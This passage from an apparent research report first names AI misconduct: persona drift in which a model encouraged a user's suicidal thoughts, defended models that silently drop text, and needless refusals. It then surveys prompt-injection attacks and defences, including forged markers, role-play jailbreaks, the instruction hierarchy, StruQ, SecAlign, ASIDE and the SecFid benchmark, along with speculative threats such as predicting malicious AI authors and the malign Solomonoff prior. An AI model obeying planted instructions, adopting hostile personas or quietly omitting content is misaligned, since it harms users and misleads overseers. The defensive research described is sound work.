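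Reports from other agents are also untrusted content, however, and an attacker could corrupt them. On Microsoft's platform, agents rated one another with votes and comments. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. A registry that ran its own tests would be harder to manipulate in this way. But a provider could pass the tests and then change what its server does, and if the description stayed the same, its hash and signature would still match.

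## Is it dangerous for an AI to simulate or reason about an adversary?

In the attacks described so far, an outsider supplied the hostile text. An AI can also produce an adversary's words itself, for example when a user asks it to play a villain or when it tries to predict what an attacker will do. This is often useful. An email assistant that can work out why a stranger wants tax records is more likely to refuse to send them.

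Researchers have given three reasons why simulating or reasoning about an adversary might be dangerous. A model that plays a hostile character may start to behave like that character. A model that predicts how a text continues may predict that its author is malicious, and so write what that author would write. A reasoner that considers every possible explanation of its observations may give weight to explanations containing agents who want to steer it. Experiments partly support the first concern, but the other two rest almost entirely on argument.

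### Playing a hostile character

A language model first learns to continue text by all kinds of authors, and its developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how firmly three open models keep to that character. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an analyst, a jester or a ghost, and recorded its average hidden state in each. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal answers gave them a direction in the hidden states, which they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it is keeping to its usual character.

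The researchers also tested 1,100 prompts that each paired a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it, such as an extremist. Depending on the model, 65.3–88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the question alone. A role can therefore override safety training. But someone who asks a model to answer as an extremist is asking for an extremist's answer, so this result doesn't show that a role affects a model's behavior beyond what the user requested.

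Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. The model first took on a role and answered an unrelated question, then got a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the assistant. The instruction to play the role was still in the model's input at the second question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a character persists after the user ends the role-play.

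A model's drift away from its assistant persona may not last long. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the persona when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in how close the model was to the persona, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. They concluded that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message. Drift can still do harm while it lasts. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

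To limit drift, the researchers stopped the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant end. At several layers, they replaced each hidden state *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of *h* along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the formula changes nothing. If it is 2 below τ and *v* has length 1, the formula adds 2*v* to *h*, which brings the position back to τ. In two of the models, this change reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of ability. All the models had originally given harmful answers at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter of these two models' answers would still be harmful.

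This edit clearly changed the models' behavior, unlike Mogford's edits along the role probe's direction, so it is stronger evidence of a cause. Edits can also bring out a hostile character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a pair of transcripts in which Gemma-3-27B was told to play a sadist. It refused at first, but after a small shift in its hidden states it spoke enthusiastically in the sadist's voice.

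Lu and colleagues measured what models wrote in conversations without tools. They showed that a role can change a model's answers, but they did not test whether an email assistant playing a thief would send out the tax records.

### Predicting a malicious author

A model could also produce hostile text when nobody has asked it to play anyone. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a language model that only predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, such a model infers what kind of world the document probably came from, including who wrote it, and continues accordingly. The danger arises when the most likely author is an AI with bad intentions:

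1. A user wants research beyond what people can currently produce, so they give the model the opening of a paper, dated next year, that fully solves the problem of making AI safe.
2. The model considers who could have written such a paper. People are unlikely to solve the problem within a year, so an advanced AI becomes a plausible author.
3. Some advanced AIs might publish a false solution to manipulate whoever reads it. If the model considers this the likeliest origin of the paper, it predicts that AI's text.
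4. The user reads the prediction as honest research and acts on it.

The better the requested text, the more likely its author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where the players in an exceptionally strong game were probably human in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022.

The inference in step 2 follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds between two explanations by how much more likely the evidence is under one than the other. Suppose the model initially rates a human author 1,000 times as likely as a malicious AI, but rates the AI 10,000 times as likely as a human to produce a paper like this one. It then rates the AI ten times as likely to be the author. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a demanding request can outweigh a strong initial presumption that the author is human.

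A model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than the malicious AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who is trying their best to act like a malicious superintelligence, even though that person has only human abilities. The model can also predict malicious AIs when its training data contains none, as long as it understands that they could exist.

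The evidence for this is slight. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended by saying that an AI had written it. This suggests that the model inferred from its own text that the author was an AI, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that its later training may have taught it to describe itself that way. They also aren't sure that models trained on human feedback still behave like predictors. Lu and colleagues found that such training moves a model towards one character but holds it there only loosely, so the argument may partly apply to current assistants.

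Hubinger and colleagues propose, as their main remedy, having the model predict people, ideally people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. To make this easier, developers could label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a text from a particular site at a particular time, and the model would be less likely to predict a joke, a forgery or text written by an AI. This works only if the labels are reliable, so developers would have to commit to never falsifying them.

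Text dated in the future is more likely to come from an AI, but a request for an extraordinary paper dated today is so implausible that the model may treat it as evidence that something strange has happened, such as a hidden superintelligence already at work. Developers could remove from the training data any information that makes the request implausible, though the model might then learn to predict the removal. Hubinger and colleagues also recognise that predicting the future is safe mainly if the future is safe. If malicious AIs are likely to exist by then, the model is likely to predict them, so the method fails when people most need it.

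### The Solomonoff prior

The most abstract version of the worry concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody could build. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to different possibilities before it sees any evidence. In the *Solomonoff prior*, also called the universal prior, every possible explanation is a computer program that prints a sequence of data. A program that is *L* bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, and the probability of a sequence *x* is

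P(x) = the sum of 2^−L over all programs that print x.

Short programs therefore get far more weight than long ones. A program 20 bits shorter than another gets 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. To predict what follows 0101, the reasoner compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight, so a short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes at once. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because that would involve running every possible program, including those that never stop. Theorists use it as a model of perfect prediction.

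### How simulated agents could influence a prediction

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of the programs could manipulate anyone who relied on it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict a stream of data and will base an important decision on the prediction. The argument then goes as follows:

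1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it and gain control of much of it.
3. These beings could discover that their laws are simple, and realise that programs simulating their universe have a large weight in the prior.
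4. They could look for other universes in which someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and work out what data that person has seen.
5. They could then reproduce this data in a part of their own universe that a short program would be likely to read out, such as a particular cell of the grid.
6. The program that reads out this cell has now predicted the data correctly, so it keeps its weight. When the important decision comes, the beings change the output to favour the choice they want.

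The argument works only if the beings' program can compete with the ordinary explanation of the data, a program that simulates our universe and reads out what the observer sees. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why it might. The ordinary program has to specify our laws of physics and then the observer's location in our universe, which could take many bits. The beings simulate only observers who make important decisions, which determines much of the location without their program having to specify it. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether the beings' laws of physics take more bits to specify than the observer's location does.

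Nobody knows which program is shorter, and a difference of only 20 bits would be enough to settle which one dominates. Xu guesses that a suitable universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, or 80 to 8,000 bits, which is far too wide a range to answer the question.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to lie must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it has to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the program only has to specify a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide when to lie.

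Another objection is that different beings would want different things, so their influence would cancel out. Xu answers that the weights fall so quickly with program length that the simplest universe might dominate, and that beings in only a few universes would care about any given decision. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that the attack could work.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a more basic objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. On this view, the beings can influence the Solomonoff prior, but they live inside a computer program and no program can calculate that prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At most they could simulate someone using an approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, because nobody can wait for a whole universe to run, and the beings' own program is extremely slow, so they couldn't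 influence it.

A commenter replied that the beings would not need to simulate the whole process. An expert who advises a government can often guess how officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist accepts that such shortcuts might exist, but notes that the argument depends on them and that its defenders have not shown that they do.

A mathematical bound also limits how often the reasoner can be wrong. A commenter on Wyeth's post considers a version of the prior that includes only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total prediction error can exceed that of any efficient program by no more than that program's length in bits. This rules out constant manipulation, but another commenter points out that an agent could predict accurately for years and lie only when it matters. The bound allows many such lies. If the best program is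 1,000 bits long, the reasoner could still make about 150 predictions that give only a 1% probability to what actually happens, because each one adds about 6.6 bits to the total error.

Wyeth adds that the beings' universe must be simple yet produce intelligent life fairly early, and that the beings must have enough computing power to run the simulations and care enough about other universes to use it this way. Their program also loses weight each time an important decision passes without interference. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" That seems fair, since every step is possible but nobody has shown that all of them are true at once.

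### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

A similar problem could affect an AI that doesn't use the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi (2024) describes an honest forecasting AI that must predict whether people will later approve of a decision to go to war. Ordinary calculation favours war, but the AI also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that it may be in a simulation. If it concludes that it probably is, its honest forecast depends on what the people running the simulation would do.

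Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), an article on the website Arbital, explains how a distant superintelligence could influence an AI that reasons about who might be simulating it. Suppose developers build an AI to do what its programmers really want, and it identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence, perhaps built by an alien civilisation, could run many simulations of this AI. If the AI believes that most copies of itself are in these simulations, it will conclude that the superintelligence probably causes the keystrokes, and may start to serve the superintelligence.

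Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which an AI could be compromised by reasoning about a distant superintelligence. The AI must reason about what causes its observations. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to choose their actions by considering how other minds will predict them. And its goals must depend on beliefs about its surroundings that such reasoning can change. The superintelligence doesn't have to send anything, because the AI is compromised by its own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would prefer to be believed without running any simulations.

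On Arbital, one commenter argues that people could correct the AI's mistakes, and that after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation, the AI should learn that it isn't. In reply, another commenter questions whether the belief would be a mistake. If the superintelligence really ran a million simulations, most copies of the AI would be right to think they were in one. Removing only false beliefs would then not protect the original AI. Nobody has observed such an attack, and it requires an AI that acts on this kind of speculation.

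### Simulating less, or not at all

A companion page, *Modeling distant superintelligences*, describes further dangers. An AI might simulate a hostile mind in such detail that the simulated mind takes control of the AI. The AI might give in to threats it imagines the other mind making. It might also simulate beings who can suffer, and so harm them.

Simulating an adversary in less detail would help with some of these dangers. A short description of an attacker's goals can't take over a computer or feel pain. But a rough imitation of a malicious AI can still write dangerous advice, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, and an AI can imagine a threat without knowing much about who is making it. Less detail may also help with hostile characters. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests to write in a particular voice tended to move models away from the assistant persona, while well-defined tasks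 kept them near it. This suggests that asking a model to list what an attacker might do is safer than asking it to speak as the attacker, though the researchers didn't compare the two directly.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends building the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about aliens at all, because no known task requires it. This would be difficult because a capable AI might consider aliens when it tries to explain why people have never detected any. One commenter on the related page thinks it is futile to try to keep sophisticated AIs from ideas that people can easily have. Developers would also need a reliable way to recognise the forbidden thoughts. The rule would not extend to ordinary attackers, because an AI that never thought about them would be worse at security work.

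Christiano was unconvinced that a simulated superintelligence might break out. He thought worries that sound crazy need especially strong support, because poorly supported ones make it harder to get people to listen to the real ones. Yudkowsky replied that he meant an AI whose goals keep it from fully using its great abilities, and that a hostile mind simulated inside it would not have that restraint.

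### Refusing to give in to imagined threats

Another safeguard is a policy of never giving in to a threat that the AI has only imagined. The reasoning comes from the incentives of the person making the threat. Suppose a threat costs *c* to make, gains *G* if the target gives in, and succeeds with probability *p*. It is worth making only if

p × G > c.

If the target never gives in, *p* is zero and the adversary can only lose money by making the threat. An adversary who can predict this has no reason to make the threat, and an AI that models the adversary correctly should expect no threat. A policy of never giving in works only if the AI adopts it before it starts thinking about the threat and the adversary's choice depends on how the AI will respond.

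A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed this as an answer to the malign-prior argument. The simulated beings would interfere only with reasoners who would comply, so a reasoner who would refuse has little reason to think the beings are simulating it. Another commenter objected that the beings' influence might not look like a threat. The reasoner might come to believe that most of its options would end in disaster, with no sign of where the belief came from. It couldn't protect itself by refusing to act on its beliefs, because it needs them to make any choice.

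The policy therefore protects an AI against blackmail it can recognise, but not against a false prediction that it mistakes for its own judgement. The policy also shouldn't lead the AI to ignore real threats. If a stranger's email threatens to publish a company's files unless someone pays, the AI should tell the user but not send the money.

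## Can a model be trained to read text without obeying it, and does it still understand the text?

An assistant that reports a threat in an email instead of giving in to it has to understand the message without obeying it. Developers have tried to give models this ability by marking untrusted text, training on examples of attacks, and changing the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They usually measure how often the model obeys planted instructions. But a model can score perfectly by omitting those instructions from its output, which leaves a user who wanted the whole document translated with an incomplete translation.

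### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal definition of what these methods aim for. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. Its output, g(s, d), is a probability distribution over possible answers. They then add an extra request *x*, either to the instruction or to the data, and compare the results:

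sep(g) = the average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)).

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, the plus sign joins two texts, and the average is over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that joins its two inputs into one text scores zero, because it gives the same answers wherever the request appears. A model gets a high score if it carries out the request only when it is part of the instruction.

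Nobody can compare every possible answer, so the researchers look for a single telltale word. In one of their examples, the instruction is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The extra request is to say what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in a verdict on the passage unless the model has followed the extra request.

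Suppose a model gives the telltale word in 80 of 100 such cases when the request is in the instruction. In 50 of those 80, it also wrongly gives the word when the request is in the data. It doesn't in the other 30, so its separation score is 30/80, or 37.5%. Zverev and colleagues also report a utility score, the share of requests the model carries out when they are in the instruction, which is 80% here.

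Nine models from 2024 or earlier had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The researchers suggest that more capable models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they carry out the request in the data as well as the assigned task. When the researchers trained the seven open models to ignore requests in the data, the average separation score rose from 37.5% to 95.5%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50%. Llama 2 7B's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The training had made the models less likely to carry out a request even when it appeared in the instructions.

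The separation score also doesn't show whether a model that replies "negative" read the question about crows as part of the passage or skipped it.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence, *spotlighting*, requires no training. The application changes how untrusted text looks, and the prompt tells the model what the change means. The application might put the text between two markers, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text. Encoding makes a planted command look different from the developer's instructions, but the model must decode the text well enough to do its task.

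Zverev and colleagues tried a similar method, choosing the prompt and markers that worked best for each model. GPT-4's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility also rose. GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, which may have given it an unfair advantage. The open models improved much less, from 37.5% to 52.6% on average, and one did not improve at all, so marking text as data does not ensure that a model treats it as data.

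### Training on conflicts between sources

OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking of sources in its *Model Spec*, known as the *instruction hierarchy*. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a procedure that starts with every possible response and goes through the sources in order of rank. At each source, the procedure keeps only the responses that satisfy that source's instructions, but it skips those instructions if no responses would remain.

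OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to an equation. The tutor can't follow both instructions, so it follows the developer's and gives a hint instead. If the student had asked for help in French, the tutor could have followed both.

This procedure deals with conflicts, so it doesn't settle the tax-records case by itself. An assistant can both summarise an email and forward the tax records, so the stranger's request doesn't conflict with any other instruction unless someone has forbidden forwarding. The *Model Spec* covers this case by giving tool results no authority of their own.

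Guo and colleagues identify three difficulties in training a model on the hierarchy. The model may fail because the task itself is hard, a second model that grades the answers may make mistakes, and the model may learn to refuse everything. They therefore used very simple tasks that a short program could grade, and included harmless requests that the model had to fulfil.

In a typical task, a high-ranking message limits the model to answering "Yes" or "No". An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the target model break this rule, tests it on the target's current version, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The researchers then reward the target model for following the rule. The attacks get harder as training continues because the target model keeps improving.

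After the researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Most of these benchmarks test conflicts between a system or developer message and a user's message, so they are weak evidence about resistance to hostile emails and web pages. In two separate tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks on agents, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. People who could revise their attacks still succeeded on some tasks.

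The model's results in science and mathematics hardly changed. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues describe these drops as slight regressions, while OpenAI's announcement lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

A model can appear robust because it refuses too often. When Guo and colleagues trained a model without the tasks that penalise needless refusals, its average robustness was 95.7%, slightly higher than after the full training. But it passed only 83.1% of the tests for needless refusal, compared with 95% after the full training, and its helpfulness score in sensitive conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

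### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines markers with training. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and ordinary software joins them using *reserved tokens*, which have no other use. The software deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until none remains, because deleting one forgery can join the text on either side into another.

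The researchers then trained the model on a mixture of examples, half of which were ordinary instructions with their data. In most of the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, either directly or after a fake answer and imitation markers that made the first task look finished. The correct response always answered the real instruction.

StruQ tested its defence on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The strongest handwritten attack used a fake answer and exact copies of the markers. It succeeded 96% of the time on undefended models and never on defended ones, where no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The quality of the models' ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks optimised by computer using the model's internal calculations still succeeded against the defence more than half the time.

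*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness partly to the training target. StruQ trains the model to make the right answer more likely, but doesn't directly train it to make the attacker's answer less likely. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers the other's. But a language model has an enormous number of possible answers, so the added probability can come from answers other than the attacker's. For example, the right answer can rise from 20% to 30% while the attacker's answer stays at 10% and all other answers fall from 70% to 60% in total.

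SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same input. One answer follows the real instruction, the other follows the planted one, and the model learns to prefer the first. A common formula for such training, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training penalises a weak preference. The loss *L* falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the other, than it was before this training.

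On five models, no handwritten attack succeeded against SecAlign. Optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most tests, less than a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. The models' ordinary answers were about as good as before.

Both methods also teach the model to skip text that some tasks require it to process, a side effect these tests could not detect. StruQ's training examples add a second instruction to the data but keep the original correct answer, so the model learns to answer as if the added text were not there. SecAlign's stated goal is also for the model to ignore injected text. That is right for answering a question, but a model trained this way to translate learns to leave the injected sentence out of the translation.

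### Giving data tokens a different form

Two methods make a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model, depend on the token's role, such as instruction or data. *Instructional segment embedding* (ISE) adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding. The model learns one such list for each role during training. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged.

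ASIDE rotates the embedding by splitting it into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new pair has the same length as the old one but is at right angles to it, so a word in an email enters the model in a different form from the same word in the developer's instructions. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to learn, but the model still needs some further training to adapt to it.

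The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training them on about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of models that had the same training but only markers and a prompt. ISE gave no consistent improvement. ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but on another the rate fell only from 45% to 36%.

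To see why ISE did worse, the researchers trained classifiers to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Both ISE and ASIDE made the two perfectly distinguishable at the input. With ISE, the distinction faded in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model, while ASIDE preserved it better. The argument about inseparability assumed that trusted and untrusted text keep overlapping inside the model. ASIDE reduces that overlap, though a classifier's success on a set of examples doesn't prove that none is left.

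They also tested whether the rotation caused the added resistance. They left an ASIDE model and its input text unchanged but gave the planted request the embeddings of an instruction. The model then obeyed it almost twice as often. The edits to role directions described earlier hardly changed the attack success rate, so this is clearer evidence that a role signal affects obedience.

ASIDE works best when the application knows in advance what is data. An email client can treat every message as data. This is harder for a coding assistant, because its user may want it to follow the instructions in a project's documentation. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, in which each token had one fixed role.

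### What a forged tag can do

An attacker may try to end the untrusted part of the input early by writing a fake closing marker, followed by what looks like a message from the developer. Spotlighting with fixed, visible markers is the most vulnerable to this, because anyone who knows the closing marker can type it. Using a new random marker for each document prevents this attack. Encoding also prevents it, because the application encodes the fake marker along with the rest of the document.

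With the instruction hierarchy, an attacker usually can't insert the real role tags, but the model still has to disregard imitations of them, and the role probes suggest this is difficult. Guo and colleagues included fake system messages in their tests and found that training made the model more resistant to them.

StruQ's software removes exact copies of the markers it uses to separate instructions from data, so an attacker has to use a near copy, such as one with a spelling mistake or a different number of symbols. Chen and colleagues tried nine such variants. The most effective succeeded 96% of the time on models without the defence and 1% of the time on models with it. SecAlign also uses markers and includes forged ones in its training, but it too depends on the application to keep out exact copies.

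A forged tag cannot change a token's role in ISE or ASIDE, because the application supplies the role separately from the text. The model might still obey text that it correctly represents as data. The application could also supply the wrong role, for example if an assistant saves a note from a hostile email and the application later labels that note as instructions.

### Telling obedience, consideration and omission apart

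Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built the SecFid benchmark in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* to find out what models do with planted text when they don't obey it. The benchmark measures *security*, the share of cases in which the model does not obey the text, and *fidelity*, the share in which it does not omit it.

One of their examples asks for a list of the universities in a passage, which mentions the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Iowa. If an attacker adds an order to reply with a certain word, a model that considers the order and one that skips it will both list the same two universities. Hermon and colleagues instead add a question about which state Stanford University is in. The three kinds of behaviour then give different answers:

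- A model that obeys the question answers "California".
- A model that considers it as part of the passage lists three universities, including Stanford.
- A model that leaves it out lists only two.

The benchmark has 1,168 cases. The model lists items in 310 of them, counts items in 307, translates a text in 278 and edits one in 273. The translated or edited text should still contain the planted question. About two-thirds of the planted questions come with persuasive wording, such as a claim that the original task is finished. Programs graded the answers, and their grades for translations agreed with a person's judgement in about 90% of a sample of 99.

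The researchers tested 48 configurations, covering 15 models, some at several levels of reasoning, and eight versions with added defences. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the share of cases in which the model handled the planted text as part of its material, whether or not it also obeyed that text.

| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Handled as material |
|---|---|---|---|
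| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
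| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.4% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 87.3% | 88.0% | 81.9% |

Hermon and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff between security and fidelity, and that no model does very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, but it answered the planted question more than half the time. After SecAlign training it almost never answered the question, but it left the question out in 29% of cases, up from 3.5%.

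However, the fidelity figures overstate the performance of models that obey the planted question. A model that answers "California" and lists no universities has failed at its task, but the case still counts towards its fidelity because it didn't leave out the planted question. When the task was to list items, Llama 3.3 70B's fidelity was 100%, although it included the extra item only 65.8% of the time.

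A stricter test is whether the model treats the planted text as material to work on and doesn't obey it. SecAlign clearly helped by this measure. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate from at most 47.8%, since the model obeyed the planted text in all other cases, to at least 69.4%. The training taught the model to handle planted text without obeying it, but also to skip text it would previously have kept.

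This effect varies by task. With SecAlign, the 70B model left out the planted question in about 10% of listing and counting tasks, but in 46.4% of translations and 52.7% of edits. Someone using such a model to translate a contract could get a translation that omits a clause because the clause reads like a command.

A high level of reasoning had a similar effect across seven commercial models, raising security by 12.6 percentage points on average and lowering fidelity by 0.9. Hermon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly prevents obedience and doesn't reliably improve how models handle the text. But the share of cases in which models handled the text as material rose by 10.6 points. In most cases where reasoning prevented obedience, the models seem to have answered correctly instead. The fidelity score doesn't reflect this improvement because obedient answers were never counted as omissions.

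### How each defence reached its security

Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the planted question in 574 cases. With SecAlign, it treated the question as material to work on in 54% of these cases and left it out in 36.6%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with a Few DefensiveTokens* presents a method that doesn't alter the model itself but adds a few special tokens to the input, with embeddings chosen to make the model resist attacks. With DefensiveTokens, the model treated the question as material in 26.8% of the cases and left it out in 60.3%. The two defences are almost equally secure, so a test that counted only successful attacks would miss this difference.

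ASIDE's fidelity of 75.3% is also misleading, because it includes the 31.5% of cases in which its answer fitted none of the three outcomes, for example because it was incoherent or off topic. The rotation may not be the cause of these answers. The ASIDE and ISE models probably came from Zverev and colleagues' project, which started from models without instruction training and gave them only a modest amount. Meta trained the ordinary Llama assistant much more thoroughly, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in general ability.

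Hermon and colleagues also planted text in tool results, in 252 agent tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never called the attacker's tool, and their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. The 70B model with SecAlign resisted 98% of the attacks, but its fidelity was only 31.7%, which the researchers see as the same trade-off. But the undefended Llama models did worse than the three commercial models on both measures, resisting about 73% of the attacks with fidelity of 41–44%, so better models can improve on both at once.

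The agents also differed in whether they mentioned what they had left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted the planted text in 118 tasks and acknowledged it every time, so it had evidently understood the text well enough to recognise the problem. The 70B model with SecAlign omitted it in 172 tasks and gave no sign of this in 122 of them. Both kinds of omission count the same in the fidelity measure, but a user who is told about a suspicious request can go and look at it.

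### Training a model to keep the text

If models leave text out because their training rewarded leaving it out, different training should help. Hermon and colleagues took the 8B model with SecAlign and trained it further with DPO. They ranked answers that treated the planted text as material to work on highest, answers that left it out second, and answers that obeyed it lowest. They made 2,894 pairs of answers from the listing, counting and translation tasks, and kept the editing task only for testing.

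On editing, the model kept the planted text in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%. It left the text out in 16.8% of cases instead of 53.5%, and obeyed it in 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The training therefore carried over to an unfamiliar task without reducing security on these questions. The experiment covers one small model and one new task, with planted questions of the same kind in training and testing. But the result suggests that much of the lost fidelity came from what the earlier training rewarded, and that developers can recover it.

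### Choosing between the two errors

When a system can't tell whether a passage is an attack, it has to risk one of the two errors. Hermon and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack, and C_fid the cost of dropping legitimate text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it costs (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping is cheaper when

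α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

Suppose a contract translation service with no tools finds a clause that reads like a command, and estimates a 10% probability that it is an attack. Omitting a real clause would cost the client $1,000, while an attack would only spoil the translation, which costs $50 to redo. Keeping the clause has an expected cost of $5, and dropping it has an expected cost of $900. With these costs, the service should keep a passage unless the probability of an attack is above about 95%.

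The measured rates can also help it choose a model. When translating, Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the planted text 70.5% of the time and left it out 4.3% of the time. With SecAlign, the figures were 2.2% and 46.4%. If the models treat a clause that reads like a command in the same way, the expected cost for each such clause is

- without SecAlign: 0.705 × $50 + 0.043 × $1,000 = about $78
- with SecAlign: 0.022 × $50 + 0.464 × $1,000 = about $465

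The undefended model is the better choice for this service, even though it obeys attacks far more often. For an assistant that can pay invoices, obeying an attack might cost $20,000 and missing a sentence $100. At the same rates of obeying and missing, the undefended model would cost about $14,100 for each such passage, and the model with SecAlign about $490.

Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have more than two options. A system could keep the text but give it no authority, ask the user, or send the passage to a person for review, though each takes some time or effort. A model that reliably considered text without obeying it would rarely face the choice.

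These calculations also depend on rates that may change. The companies behind the commercial models in SecFid have since released newer ones, which may do better on both measures. The benchmark's planted questions were fixed in advance, and an attacker who revised the planted text for a particular model could make that model obey more often. For an assistant that handles payments, an increase in SecAlign's rate of obedience from 2.2% to 10% would raise the expected cost of each passage from about $490 to more than $2,000.

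## How often do attackers still succeed against trained and filtered models?

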